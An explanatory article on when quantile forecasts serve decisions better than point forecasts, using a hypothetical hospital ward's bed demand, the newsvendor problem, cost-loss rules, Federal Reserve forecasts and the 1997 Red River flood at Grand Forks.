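# Quantile forecasts and point forecasts for decisions under uncertainty, and when a simple quantile model is preferable

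## What a point forecast and a quantile forecast each report

A point forecast gives a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as next month's sales or the peak height of a river. A quantile forecast gives a number and the probability, such as 0.5 or 0.9, that the outcome will be at or below it. Forecasters often issue quantiles at several probabilities, which gives users a range of outcomes and shows roughly how likely each part of the range is. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that need this information. Health authorities plan hospital capacity, grid operators balance supply and demand, and financial risk managers care more about the extremes of a distribution than about its average.

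Anyone acting on a forecast has to decide whether several quantiles would be more useful than one number. If so, they also have to decide whether to get the quantiles from a simple method, such as sorting past outcomes and reading off the ones near the top, or from an elaborate statistical or machine-learning model.

### Twenty weeks on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital must decide how many beds to staff on a ward next week. It has records of 20 past weeks that resemble the coming one. Sorted from lowest to highest, the numbers of beds that patients needed were:

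8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 22, 28, 40

The figures are invented, but real bed planners have the same problem. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for planners at a London teaching hospital. Four times a day, the planners wanted to know how many beds emergency patients would need over the next four and eight hours. According to the paper, most hospitals forecast this with a rolling average for each day of the week, which gives one number. The London system gives a probability for every possible number of admissions.

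The full set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to all possible values of a future quantity is called a predictive distribution. The 20 weeks can serve as one if no week is a better guide to next week than the others. Each week then has a probability of 1/20. Two of the weeks needed 14 beds, so the probability of needing exactly 14 next week is 2/20, or 10%. A reader can check every probability in this distribution by counting, but the distribution is crude because it gives 18 beds and 41 beds no chance, although either is possible.

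### One number from the distribution

A point forecast summarizes a distribution as a single number, but which number depends on the reference work. In *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, it is the expected value, or mean. In the textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty*, it is the most likely outcome. On the ward, the mean is 303/20 = 15.15 beds. There is no single most likely outcome, because 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 beds each occurred twice and no number occurred more often. The median, the middle of the sorted list, is 13.

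Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, defines a point forecast more broadly, as any feature of the predictive distribution, provided someone specifies which, but often nobody does. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observe that forecasters asked for their best prediction may report means, medians or modes, or some other quantile if they think errors in one direction are worse. Two analysts who forecast 13 and 15 for next week may therefore be reporting different features of the same predictive distribution.

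### Quantiles and prediction intervals

The quantile at level τ (the Greek letter tau, a probability between 0 and 1) is the smallest value y for which F(y), the share of the distribution at or below y, is at least τ. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) gives this standard definition. For the ward's data, the 0.9 quantile is the smallest number of beds with at least 90% of the weeks, or 18 weeks, at or below it. With the weeks sorted from fewest to most beds needed, the eighteenth needed 22, so the 0.9 quantile is 22. The same procedure gives 17 at level 0.8 and 9 at level 0.1. The median is the quantile at level 0.5.

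| Beds | Weeks at or below | Weeks above | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 0.1 quantile |
| 13 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | Median (0.5 quantile) |
| 15.15 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | Mean |
| 17 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.8 quantile |
| 22 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.9 quantile |
| 40 | 20 of 20 (100%) | None | Highest on record |

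Because some weeks have the same value, the share of weeks at or below 9 and 13 beds is higher than the quantile level. For example, no value has exactly 10% of the weeks at or below it, and 9 is the lowest value with more than 10%. Software may also return slightly different quantiles from the same data. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule that interpolates between neighbouring observations. On the ward's data, that rule would give 17.4 and 22.6 where the counting rule gives 17 and 22.

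The mean in the table is higher than the number of beds needed in 70% of weeks because a few very busy weeks pull it up. It therefore describes neither the median week nor a safe number of beds to staff. A hospital that had staffed 15 beds throughout would have run short in six of the 20 weeks.

Two quantiles together make a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. The ward's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 9 and 22 beds, which bound an 80% prediction interval, with roughly a tenth of the distribution below it and a tenth above. *Bed capacity management in times of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how planners at the University Hospital Augsburg ran a simulation 10,000 times on 3 April 2020 to forecast the intensive-care beds that COVID-19 patients and suspected cases would need on 12 April. They reported the mean of the runs and the 0.05 and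 0.95 quantiles, which bound a 90% interval. The median was 26.12 beds.

A quantile at one level is a single number in the same unit as the quantity being forecast. It is informative only when reported with its probability level, and without that level it can be mistaken for a point forecast. "Plan for 22 beds" and "we expect to need 22 beds with probability 0.9" both misstate a 0.9 quantile of 22 beds.

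### What each summary keeps and loses

A second ward that needed 15 beds in 17 of 20 weeks and 16 beds in the other three would also have a mean of 15.15. The means would not distinguish the two wards, even though the second is easy to staff and the first is not. Their quantiles would show the difference, with an 80% prediction interval of 15 to 16 beds for the second ward and 9 to 22 for the first.

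Quantiles also leave out information, because values far above a quantile can grow without changing it. If the first ward's worst week had needed 60 beds instead of 40, its mean would have risen to 16.15, but its 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles would not have changed. The mean would have risen because it depends on the size of every value, while a quantile depends on how many values lie on each side of it.

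Some forecasters report a mean and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, and derive the rest of the distribution by assuming it is normal, or bell-shaped. *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a demand forecast of 500 units with a standard deviation of 20, for which the 95% prediction interval is 460.8 to 539.2. According to the chapter, this method needs roughly symmetric errors, but the ward's data are lopsided. Their standard deviation is 7.4 beds, so the normal formula gives an 80% interval of 5.7 to 24.6 beds, and the lower end is below any week on record.

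A longer list of quantiles describes the distribution's shape in more detail. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected research groups' forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations at 23 quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99, which *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) lists in full. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes a model built to those requirements that produced all 23 quantiles for each of the next 28 days, so each forecast for one place contained 644 numbers.

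A list of quantiles covers only a limited range of levels. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) notes that a user can interpolate between the levels a model supplies, but that a model trained on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 gives no reliable estimate of the 0.01 or 0.99 quantile. The ward has a similar limit because it has only 20 weeks of data, so every quantile above the 0.95 level is the same 40 beds. Anyone who has the full distribution can compute its mean, any quantile and any interval, but nobody can reconstruct the distribution from its mean.

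### Confidence intervals, worst cases and thresholds

People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals, partly because some older textbooks called both "confidence intervals". Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses "prediction interval" for a range for a future value and "confidence interval" for a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run mean. The difference in width can be large. If we treat the 20 weeks as a sample from a long run of similar weeks, the usual formula, which is rough for data this lopsided, gives an 80% confidence interval for the mean of about 12.9 to 17.4 beds. Only 7 of the 20 weeks fell inside that range, so a hospital that used it as the likely range of next week's demand would be wrong most of the time. More records would narrow the interval by making the estimate of the mean more precise, but they would not make individual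 weeks less variable.

A high quantile is also easy to mistake for a worst case, but outcomes can exceed it. The ward's 0.9 quantile is 22 beds, and the ward needed more in two of the 20 weeks, including nearly twice as many in one of them. The "100-year flood" is a well-known source of the same confusion. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, defines it as a flood with a 1% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any one year, which makes it the 0.99 quantile of the river's yearly peak. The "500-year flood", which the companion USGS page *100 year flood* matches to a yearly chance of 0.2%, is the 0.998 quantile. Larger floods than these can happen, and floods of either size can recur at irregular intervals. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one 100-year flood.

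The flood case also shows that an estimated quantile can have its own confidence interval. For one stretch of the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS was 90% sure that the level of the 100-year flood lay between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. That range describes uncertainty about the quantile, not about next year's highest water level, which will probably be well below 20.6 feet.

The third confusion is between a quantile and the probability of crossing a fixed threshold. Suppose the ward has 20 beds and cannot add more. It needed more than 20 in three of the 20 weeks (22, 28 and 40 beds), so the chance of running out is 15%. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show a quantile and a threshold probability as two readings of one curve, the graph of F(y), with the outcome along the bottom and the cumulative probability up the side. Reading across from 0.9 on the side to the curve and then down gives the 0.9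 quantile, 22 beds. Reading up from 20 beds to the curve gives 0.85, so the chance of needing more than 20 beds is 0.15. In general, the chance of exceeding y is 1 − F(y), and for a quantity that varies smoothly, the chance of exceeding its τ quantile is 1 − τ.

Reading the curve in the wrong direction produces a bad mistake. A 0.9 quantile of 22 beds does not mean a 90% chance of needing 22 beds. The chance of needing 22 or more is 15%, and of needing more than 22 it is 10%. (With whole numbers of beds, "at least" and "more than" give different answers.)

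Whether a quantile or a threshold probability is more useful depends on what is fixed in advance. If planners can still choose the number of beds, a quantile gives them a number directly. If the number of beds is already set, or a crop dies below a certain temperature, the probability of crossing that threshold is more useful. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) forecasts this kind of probability. It uses a high quantile of a site's long-run weather record as the fixed threshold, then estimates the chance of exceeding it a few steps ahead given current conditions. A user who has only quantiles can still bracket a threshold probability. If the 0.8 quantile is 17 beds and the 0.9 quantile is 22, the chance of needing more than 20 beds is between 10% and 20%.

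### Why single numbers persist

Gneiting argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, and attributes the continued use of single values to decision making, the way markets work, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. Zaborowski and colleagues add that point forecasts fit the performance indicators organisations already use, but warn of an illusion of precision. Some of the reasons were once technical. When Chatfield wrote, most companies did not regularly produce prediction intervals for their internal forecasts, textbooks gave little guidance on computing them, and some forecasting software omitted them.

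The need to plan is a better argument for point forecasts than habit, since a ship's container takes a definite load and a contract names a definite quantity. *Choice under uncertainty* replies that this argument confuses the forecast with the decision. In its example, a firm expects to sell 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 from the manufacturer in case demand is high. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the manager who places the order has to look at a range. An analyst could calculate the order beforehand and give the manager only the 120,000, though the analyst would need more than the 100,000 forecast to calculate it.

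Chatfield describes a similar person, a sales manager who asks for one target figure because a range is too much trouble, but who still risks making too much stock or too little. The ward likewise has to choose how many beds to open next week, and whether 13, 17 or 22 is sensible depends on how bad it is to leave a bed idle compared with having no bed for a patient.

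## Why the best single number depends on the costs of error

Suppose the hospital assigns a cost to each kind of error. Each patient who needs a bed and finds none costs it 4 units, counting transfers, cancelled operations and harm, and each staffed bed that stays empty costs 1. These costs are invented, as are the 20 weeks, but they let the planners calculate what any number of beds would have cost. With 13 beds, the ward would have run short in nine of the weeks, by 68 beds in total, and would have had 25 empty beds over the rest. The total cost would have been 4 × 68 + 25 = 297, or 14.85 a week. The same calculation gives 12.85 a week for 15 beds, the rounded mean, and 12.10 for 17.

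A loss function gives a penalty for every pair of forecast and outcome. The hospital's prices define one, but forecasters more often use squared error or absolute error. The best single number for the same records is different under each of the three.

| Beds staffed | Missing beds, 20 weeks | Empty beds, 20 weeks | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average cost at 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
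| 13 | 68 | 25 | 59.35 | 4.65 | 14.85 |
| 15 | 52 | 49 | 54.75 | 5.05 | 12.85 |
| 17 | 41 | 78 | 58.15 | 5.95 | 12.10 |
| 19 | 33 | 110 | 69.55 | 7.15 | 12.10 |
| 22 | 24 | 161 | 101.65 | 9.25 | 12.85 |

### Squared error and absolute error

Squared error makes a miss of ten beds 100 times as bad as a miss of one. If the planners raise their forecast slightly, the squared error grows in weeks that needed fewer beds than forecast and shrinks in weeks that needed more, in proportion to how far off each week was. The two effects cancel when the total excess equals the total shortfall, which happens at the mean. At 15.15 beds, the ward's empty beds and its missing beds would each have totaled 51.1 over the 20 weeks.

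Under absolute error, only the number of weeks on each side of the chosen number matters. Going from 12 beds to 13 adds one bed of error in the nine weeks that needed 12 or fewer and removes one in the other 11. Going from 13 to 14 would add one bed of error in 11 weeks and remove one in nine. The planners should therefore choose 13, the median.

Both losses treat an empty bed and a missing bed as equally bad, and the hospital doesn't.

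### Whether one more bed is worth adding

Suppose the planners have settled on x beds and are considering one more. If next week's demand is above x, a patient will use the extra bed and the hospital saves the cost of a missing bed, u. If demand is x or lower, the extra bed stays empty and costs o. The chance that demand is x or lower is F(x), so the extra bed is worth adding as long as

u × (1 − F(x)) > o × F(x), which rearranges to F(x) < u / (u + o).

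The planners should keep adding beds until F(x) reaches u / (u + o). The smallest number of beds at which it does is, by the definition of a quantile, the quantile at level

τ = cost of underestimation / (cost of underestimation + cost of overestimation).

This level is called the critical ratio. For the hospital it is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the ward's 0.8 quantile is 17 beds.

Counting bed by bed in the records confirms this. Patients would have used a seventeenth bed in five of the 20 weeks, so it saves an average of 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 a week and costs 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. They would have used an eighteenth in four weeks, so it saves 0.80 and costs 0.80. The same is true of the nineteenth, because no week needed exactly 18 beds. A twentieth would save 0.60 and cost 0.85. The total is therefore 12.10 a week with 17, 18 or 19 beds, whereas a distribution without gaps would have a single best number.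 The interpolated 0.8 quantile of 17.4 would also do as well as 17 if a hospital could staff a fraction of a bed.

The best number depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Costs of 400 and 100 would give the same 17 beds, and equal costs would give the median. If a missing bed cost nine times as much as an empty one, the best number would be the 0.9 quantile, which is 22 beds.

Dividing both prices by their sum turns the hospital's cost into the pinball loss, which charges τ for each unit of underestimation and 1 − τ for each unit of overestimation. For a forecast x and an outcome y, it is

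τ × (y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − τ) × (x − y) if y is below x.

At 17 beds, the average pinball loss is 12.10 / 5 = 2.42. Gneiting cites textbooks from 1961 and 1967 for the fact that the τ quantile minimizes this loss on average. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, uses this fact to fit a model to a chosen quantile by minimizing the pinball loss over past data. The same formula can therefore be used to fit a forecast and to calculate the loss from its errors.

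### The newsvendor problem

Operations researchers call this calculation the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same mathematics to work out how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals by its depositors. The "newsboy" appeared in a 1951 book by Morse and Kimball. That same year, *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Marschak, Arrow and Harris, 1951) gave the problem its modern form, starting with a firm that knows its future demand and moving on to firms that know only the probabilities.

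Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a shop that buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears any left over at $40. The shop loses $25 of profit for each ornament it is short and $15 for each one left over, so the critical ratio is 25/40 = 0.625. It should order 7, because demand is at most 6 with probability 0.45 and at most 7 with probability 0.75. *The DNA of Supply Chains* uses the example of a perishable antibiotic. Each surplus unit spoils at a cost of $50 and each missing unit must be air-freighted at $150, so the ratio is 0.75. Average demand is five units, but the firm needs the 0.75 quantile to decide how many to stock, and it can't get that from the average alone.

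The best order can also be lower than the mean. If a seller pays $5 for an item, charges $7 and gets nothing back for leftovers, a missed sale costs $2 and an unsold item costs $5, so the ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29. If demand is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the seller should order about 39. In *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information*, Muñoz, Pineda and Morales (2020) write this ratio as (r − d)/r, where d is the cost of making an item and r is the revenue from selling it. They call the usual practice of forecasting the mean and ordering that amount "fundamentally inconsistent" for this problem.

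Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, says the problem arises when the amount needed is random, someone has to choose a quantity before finding out that amount, and the economic consequences of having too much and too little are known. The last condition is the hardest for a hospital to meet, because it can look up the cost of a nurse's shift but not the cost of turning a patient away.

### Deciding whether to protect

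Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting, such as whether a farmer covers a crop or a council grits the roads. Meteorologists describe such choices with the cost-loss model, in which protection costs C and prevents a loss of L if the danger comes. Protecting costs C, while going unprotected costs, on average, L times the probability of the danger. Protection is therefore worthwhile when that probability is higher than C/L.

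Ben Bouallègue and colleagues restate the rule in quantiles. The probability that an outcome exceeds a dangerous threshold is higher than C/L exactly when the quantile at level 1 − C/L lies above that threshold. In their example, a user for whom protection against rain costs a tenth of the possible loss should act whenever the 0.9 quantile of rainfall is above zero. The rule requires forecast probabilities that match how often things happen. If they don't match, the user has to use the forecast's past record to correct it or move the threshold.

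With C = 1 and L = 5, the level is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the same as for the beds, where the costs of error were 4 and 1. L is 5 rather than 4 because it includes the 1 that the user would have had to spend on protection anyway. Failing to protect and suffering the loss therefore costs 4 more than protecting would have, while someone who protects unnecessarily wastes 1.

Suppose the ward can open an overflow room in advance at a cost of 1 unit, and that this would prevent a loss of 5 units if more than 20 patients need beds. The 0.8 quantile is 17, below 20, so the hospital should leave the room closed. Calculating the expected loss leads to the same decision, because the chance of needing more than 20 beds is 15% and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, less than the cost of the room. If the loss instead occurred when more than 16 patients needed beds, the chance would be 25% and the expected loss would be 1.25, so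 the hospital should open the room.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe the same choice as a bet. A bettor stakes 1 and gets back 5 if the outcome exceeds a threshold. The bet is worth taking when the bettor's quantile at level (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 is above that threshold. Choosing a number of beds is a series of such bets, one for each bed, on whether demand will be high enough to fill it. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues likewise treat a continuous decision as a series of yes-or-no decisions about the next unit.

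### How an uninformed forecaster can win

Someone who asks for a forecast without saying how they will score errors can end up preferring the forecaster who knows least. Gneiting showed this with a simulated asset whose value is always positive, averages about 1 and varies widely from day to day. Three forecasters each predicted its value one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knew the process that generated the values and its volatility that day, and forecast the true mean. The optimist forecast 5 every day, and the pessimist forecast 0.05.

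Gneiting scored three forecasters on four common measures, including percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the outcome, and relative error, which divides it by the forecast. He added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows but also learns in advance which measure will apply and issues the best forecast for that measure.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
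|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error and beats her by a factor of about 18 on percentage error. The optimist beats her on relative error. The statistician has the lowest error of the three only on squared error, because it is the only one of these measures for which the mean is the right forecast.

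The asset's value is low on most days and very high on a few, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and the statistician, who forecast the mean, was too high on most days. Percentage error distorts the result further, because a positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any multiple when the outcome is close to zero. Mr. Bayes exploited this by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day, a useless forecast that scored 1.00, by far the best in the percentage-error column. Knowledge still improved scores on every measure when the forecaster knew which measure would be used.

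The simulated asset is a deliberately extreme case. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on forecasting methods, gives a milder example. For a moderately skewed distribution with a mean of 2, the best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under percentage error. If demand followed this distribution, a company that judged its forecasters by percentage error would reward them for forecasting about a third of average demand. In three surveys that Gneiting lists, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents in businesses and other organizations used percentage error.

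Gneiting recommends that, before anyone forecasts, whoever wants the forecast name either the scoring function, as happened with Mr. Bayes, or the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the 0.8 quantile. If they name the quantity, they should score forecasts with a function that the quantity minimizes on average, which he calls a consistent scoring function. The hospital could announce that a missing bed costs four times as much as an empty one, or it could ask for the 0.8 quantile and score the answers with the pinball loss at 0.8. An honest forecaster would give the same number in either case.

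### Costs that vary from unit to unit

The derivation assumed that the costs of a missing bed and an empty bed are the same for every bed, but the result holds as long as the ratio between them is the same. Suppose each bed beyond the twentieth costs 2 if it stays empty, because staffing it requires agency nurses, and 8 if it is missing, because the patients who would have used it are sicker. The ratio is still 4 to 1 at every bed, so the test for adding the next bed doesn't change and the answer is still 17.

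The general class of such losses has a simple formula. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, calls them generalized piecewise linear. Let g be any function that never decreases. The loss is

τ × (g(y) − g(x)) if the outcome y is at or above the forecast x, and (1 − τ) × (g(x) − g(y)) if it is below.

If g(x) = x, this is the pinball loss. For any other choice of g, the τ quantile still minimizes the average loss. Conversely, under some smoothness conditions, if the τ quantile is the best forecast for every distribution, the loss must have this form. Ehm and colleagues prove that every loss in the class is a weighted mixture of the yes-or-no bets described above. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, while the other losses weight some more than others.

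Wind power shows why the wider class is useful. Gneiting's slides *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* use the example of a wind farm whose output grows with the cube of the wind speed until it levels off. If the operator underestimates the wind, it must sell the surplus power at a loss, and if it overestimates, it must buy the missing power on the spot market. An error of 2 metres per second matters much more in strong wind, because the cube of the speed rises by 728 between 10 and 12 metres per second but by only 152 between 4 and 6. The cost is therefore far from proportional to the error in wind speed, but the best forecast of wind speed is still a quantile, at the level set by the two prices of power. This works because the 0.8 quantile of the power is the power produced at the 0.8 quantile of the wind speed. Means lack this property, since the cube of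 the average speed is not the average of the cubes.

### When one number is enough

These results support point forecasts, because a single user who knows both costs needs only one number as long as those costs don't change. Once the ward's planners know that the 0.8 quantile is 17, knowing the 0.1 quantile or the median would not change how many beds they staff. They don't need to forecast the whole distribution, because quantile regression can estimate the 0.8 quantile directly.

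Muñoz and colleagues argue that computing the best action for a single value of the unknown quantity is much simpler and faster than averaging the costs over many possible values. They search for the single value that leads to the lowest-cost decisions on past data. In the newsvendor problem, this amounts to fitting the order quantity itself.

The user's cost estimates don't have to be exact either. Any number of beds from 16 to 20 would cost the ward at most about 2% more than the minimum, and no number is better than 17 for any cost ratio between 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. On these data, staffing the rounded mean would cost only 6% more than the best choice, while staffing the median would cost 23% more.

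However, the argument does not justify the usual point forecast. The one number the planners need is a quantile, and a mean or a "best prediction" of unstated meaning will equal it only by luck. The argument also depends on three conditions, each of which can fail.

**The cost of a unit may depend on how many others are missing.** Suppose the hospital can absorb a shortage of up to five beds at 4 units each, but every missing bed beyond the fifth costs 8, because nearby hospitals fill up. The best number rises from 17 to 22. Now change the two busiest weeks from 28 and 40 beds to 23 and 24. The 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles stay at 17 and 22, but the best number falls to 19. No fixed quantile level can give both answers, because the best choice now depends on how far demand goes above the number of beds, and a quantile doesn't register that. (Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases,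 raises the same difficulty.)

Other costs require other summaries. If the cost grows with the square of the error but is four times as high for a shortage of beds as for a surplus, the best number is the 0.8 expectile, an asymmetric version of the mean, which for the ward is 19.8 beds. Ehm and colleagues show that expectiles also arise when a government taxes profits at one rate and lets investors deduct losses at another. In one problem that Muñoz and colleagues study, the best output for a power producer large enough to move the market price is half the ratio of two means. A single number is enough in all these cases, but someone has to work out which one, and for the hospital that requires knowing the upper part of the distribution.

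**The costs may be unknown.** If the planners don't know whether a missing bed is four or nine times as bad as an empty one, they don't know whether to staff 17 beds or 22, but they can compare the two possible mistakes. Staffing 17 when the true ratio is 9 to 1 would cost 19% more than necessary, and staffing 22 when it is 4 to 1 would cost 6% more. This comparison favours 22, but the planners can make it only if they have both quantiles and the records behind them.

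When forecasters don't state how they weigh the costs of error, users may not know which quantile a point forecast represents. In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) estimated the quantile level of the US Federal Reserve's one-quarter-ahead forecasts of economic growth, using 176 quarters from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts issued late in the preceding quarter behaved like a quantile at level 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04. Growth exceeded them only about 41% of the time, compared with the 50% a user would expect if they were medians. The method assumes that the forecasts were optimal for some quantile, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate choice from overoptimism. It also cannot identify the forecaster's loss function, because many loss functions lead to the same quantile.

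Unknown costs also make it harder to choose between forecasters. Even if two forecast the same quantile, one may do better where outcomes are low and the other where they are high, so the ranking depends on which errors the user minds more. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average score at every threshold, in a plot called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for every loss in the class.

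**The costs may change.** If the cost of an empty bed doubles from 1 to 2, the critical ratio drops to 4/6 and the best number of beds drops from 17 to 15. A planner who has kept the distribution can read the new number from it, while one who has only the 17 has to go back to the forecaster. This is a weak objection to single-number forecasts when a computer produces them, because getting a new one may take only seconds.

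An unannounced shift in the quantile level is more serious. For the Federal Reserve's main forecasts, issued around the middle of the preceding quarter, Schmidt and colleagues narrowly rejected a constant level (p = 0.05). A level that rises with expected growth fitted better. In their equation, it is 0.46 when the forecast is zero growth and 0.63 when it is 4%. They found a similar drift toward overstatement in the European weather centre ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for London when heavy rain was forecast, though in expectiles and with much stronger statistical evidence. In both series, the quantile or expectile that a forecast represents depends on how high the forecast is.

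## What a set of quantiles shows about forecasting too low or too high

A point forecast without a quantile level does not show how likely the outcome is to be higher. With several labelled quantiles, a reader can look up the chance that a plan will be too small or too large and see roughly how far off it might be.

### A plan of 13 beds and a plan of 22

The ward's 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles are 9, 13, 17 and 22 beds. They divide next week's possible demand into five bands, and comparing each band with the number of beds staffed shows what would happen under a given plan. The shares below come from the 20 weeks of records. They differ slightly from the 10%, 40%, 30%, 10% and 10% implied by the quantile levels because some values are tied.

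| Beds needed | Share of weeks | With 13 beds staffed | With 22 beds staffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 15% | 4 or more empty | 13 or more empty |
| 10 to 13 | 40% | Up to 3 empty | 9 to 12 empty |
| 14 to 17 | 25% | 1 to 4 missing | 5 to 8 empty |
| 18 to 22 | 10% | 5 to 9 missing | Up to 4 empty |
| More than 22 | 10% | 10 or more missing | 1 or more missing |

With 13 beds, the ward would run short in 45% of weeks. Most of those shortages would be of four beds or fewer, but in 10% of weeks at least ten patients would have no bed. With 22 beds, the ward would run short in only 10% of weeks but have at least five empty beds in 80% of weeks and at least nine in 55%. Over the 20 weeks, the larger plan would have prevented 44 missing beds and added 136 empty ones, about three for each missing bed prevented. The hospital should therefore prefer 22 beds if it considers a missing bed more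 than about three times as bad as an empty one.

The highest band has no upper limit, so these quantiles show how often a plan of 22 beds would fall short but not by how much. The 0.95 quantile, 28 beds, would help a little because it shows that about half of the shortages would be six beds or fewer. In the records, the other shortage was 18 beds.

### Unequal gaps around the median

The ward's 0.1 quantile is four beds below the median, and its 0.9 quantile is nine above it. Surprises on the high side are therefore more than twice as large as equally rare surprises on the low side.

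A "plus or minus" figure obscures this difference because it extends the same distance in both directions. The interval from 9 to 22 is 13 beds wide, so a planner might summarize the forecast as 13 plus or minus 6.5, or 6.5 to 19.5. Both intervals contain 17 of the 20 weeks. The weeks outside 9 to 22 needed 8, 28 and 40 beds, while those outside 6.5 to 19.5 needed 22, 28 and 40, so every miss with the plus-or-minus figure was a shortage. A planner using that figure would expect demand above 19.5 beds in one week in ten, but it happened in three of the 20. The planner would also allow for weeks with only seven patients, although no week had that few.

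The gaps between quantiles also show how many extra beds it takes to make a shortage less likely. Going from 13 beds to 17 reduces the share of weeks with a shortage from 45% to 20%, or about six percentage points per added bed. Going from 17 to 22 reduces it to 10%, or two points per added bed.

### The 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

In spring 1997, the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, after residents had spent weeks preparing for a crest of 49 feet. On 27 February, the National Weather Service had forecast a crest at East Grand Forks of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The river peaked at 54.35 feet. The flood forced most of the two cities' 60,000 people from their homes, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). The National Weather Service's *North Central US Flooding Red River Basin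 April1997* (1998), a summary of the official survey of the disaster, puts the damage in the area at $3.6 billion.

The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the survey, notes that the river had reached or exceeded the higher figure in six of 12 such outlooks between 1980 and 1997. A forecaster could have told residents that the river had about an even chance of rising above 49 feet. Instead, many users took 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest levels the river might reach. Many people felt ready because 49 feet was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, which the city had survived. The agency then repeated the figure for more than six weeks, which made it seem more certain than it was.

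The outlook also omitted the more dangerous possibility of above-normal precipitation. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* explains that forecasters considered only no further precipitation and normal precipitation. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then brought one to three inches of precipitation. On 14 April, forecasters predicted a crest of 50 feet. They raised the prediction in steps to 54 feet by the evening of 18 April, the day numerous levees failed.

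Published quantiles would have made it harder to mistake 49 feet for a maximum, but they might not have included 54 feet. A hydraulic analysis in the survey attributed most of a gap of about 3.8 feet between the forecast and actual heights to conditions in the channel, including its very gentle slope and its bridges, which made the water stand higher than the forecasters' chart indicated for a given flow. A high quantile calculated only from wetter weather scenarios would not have accounted for these conditions. The survey team recommended estimating the chance of exceeding an outlook from the record of past outlooks. That method would capture errors from every source, although a record of 12 springs is too short to show much about rare crests.

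A later review, *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, found that forecasters communicated uncertainty poorly, decision makers misunderstood it, and both groups focused too rigidly on what they thought was most likely. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reported that, even after the disaster, the agency's daily river forecasts still gave a single expected water level for each of the next four days. Their uncertainty could be several feet, and they tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times.

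### The argument for publishing several quantiles

The argument depends on three assumptions: forecasting too low or too high affects users of the same forecast differently, the forecaster does not know how it affects each of them, and each user can choose the quantile that suits them. If all three hold, publishing only one number will serve some users badly, while publishing several quantiles can serve them all.

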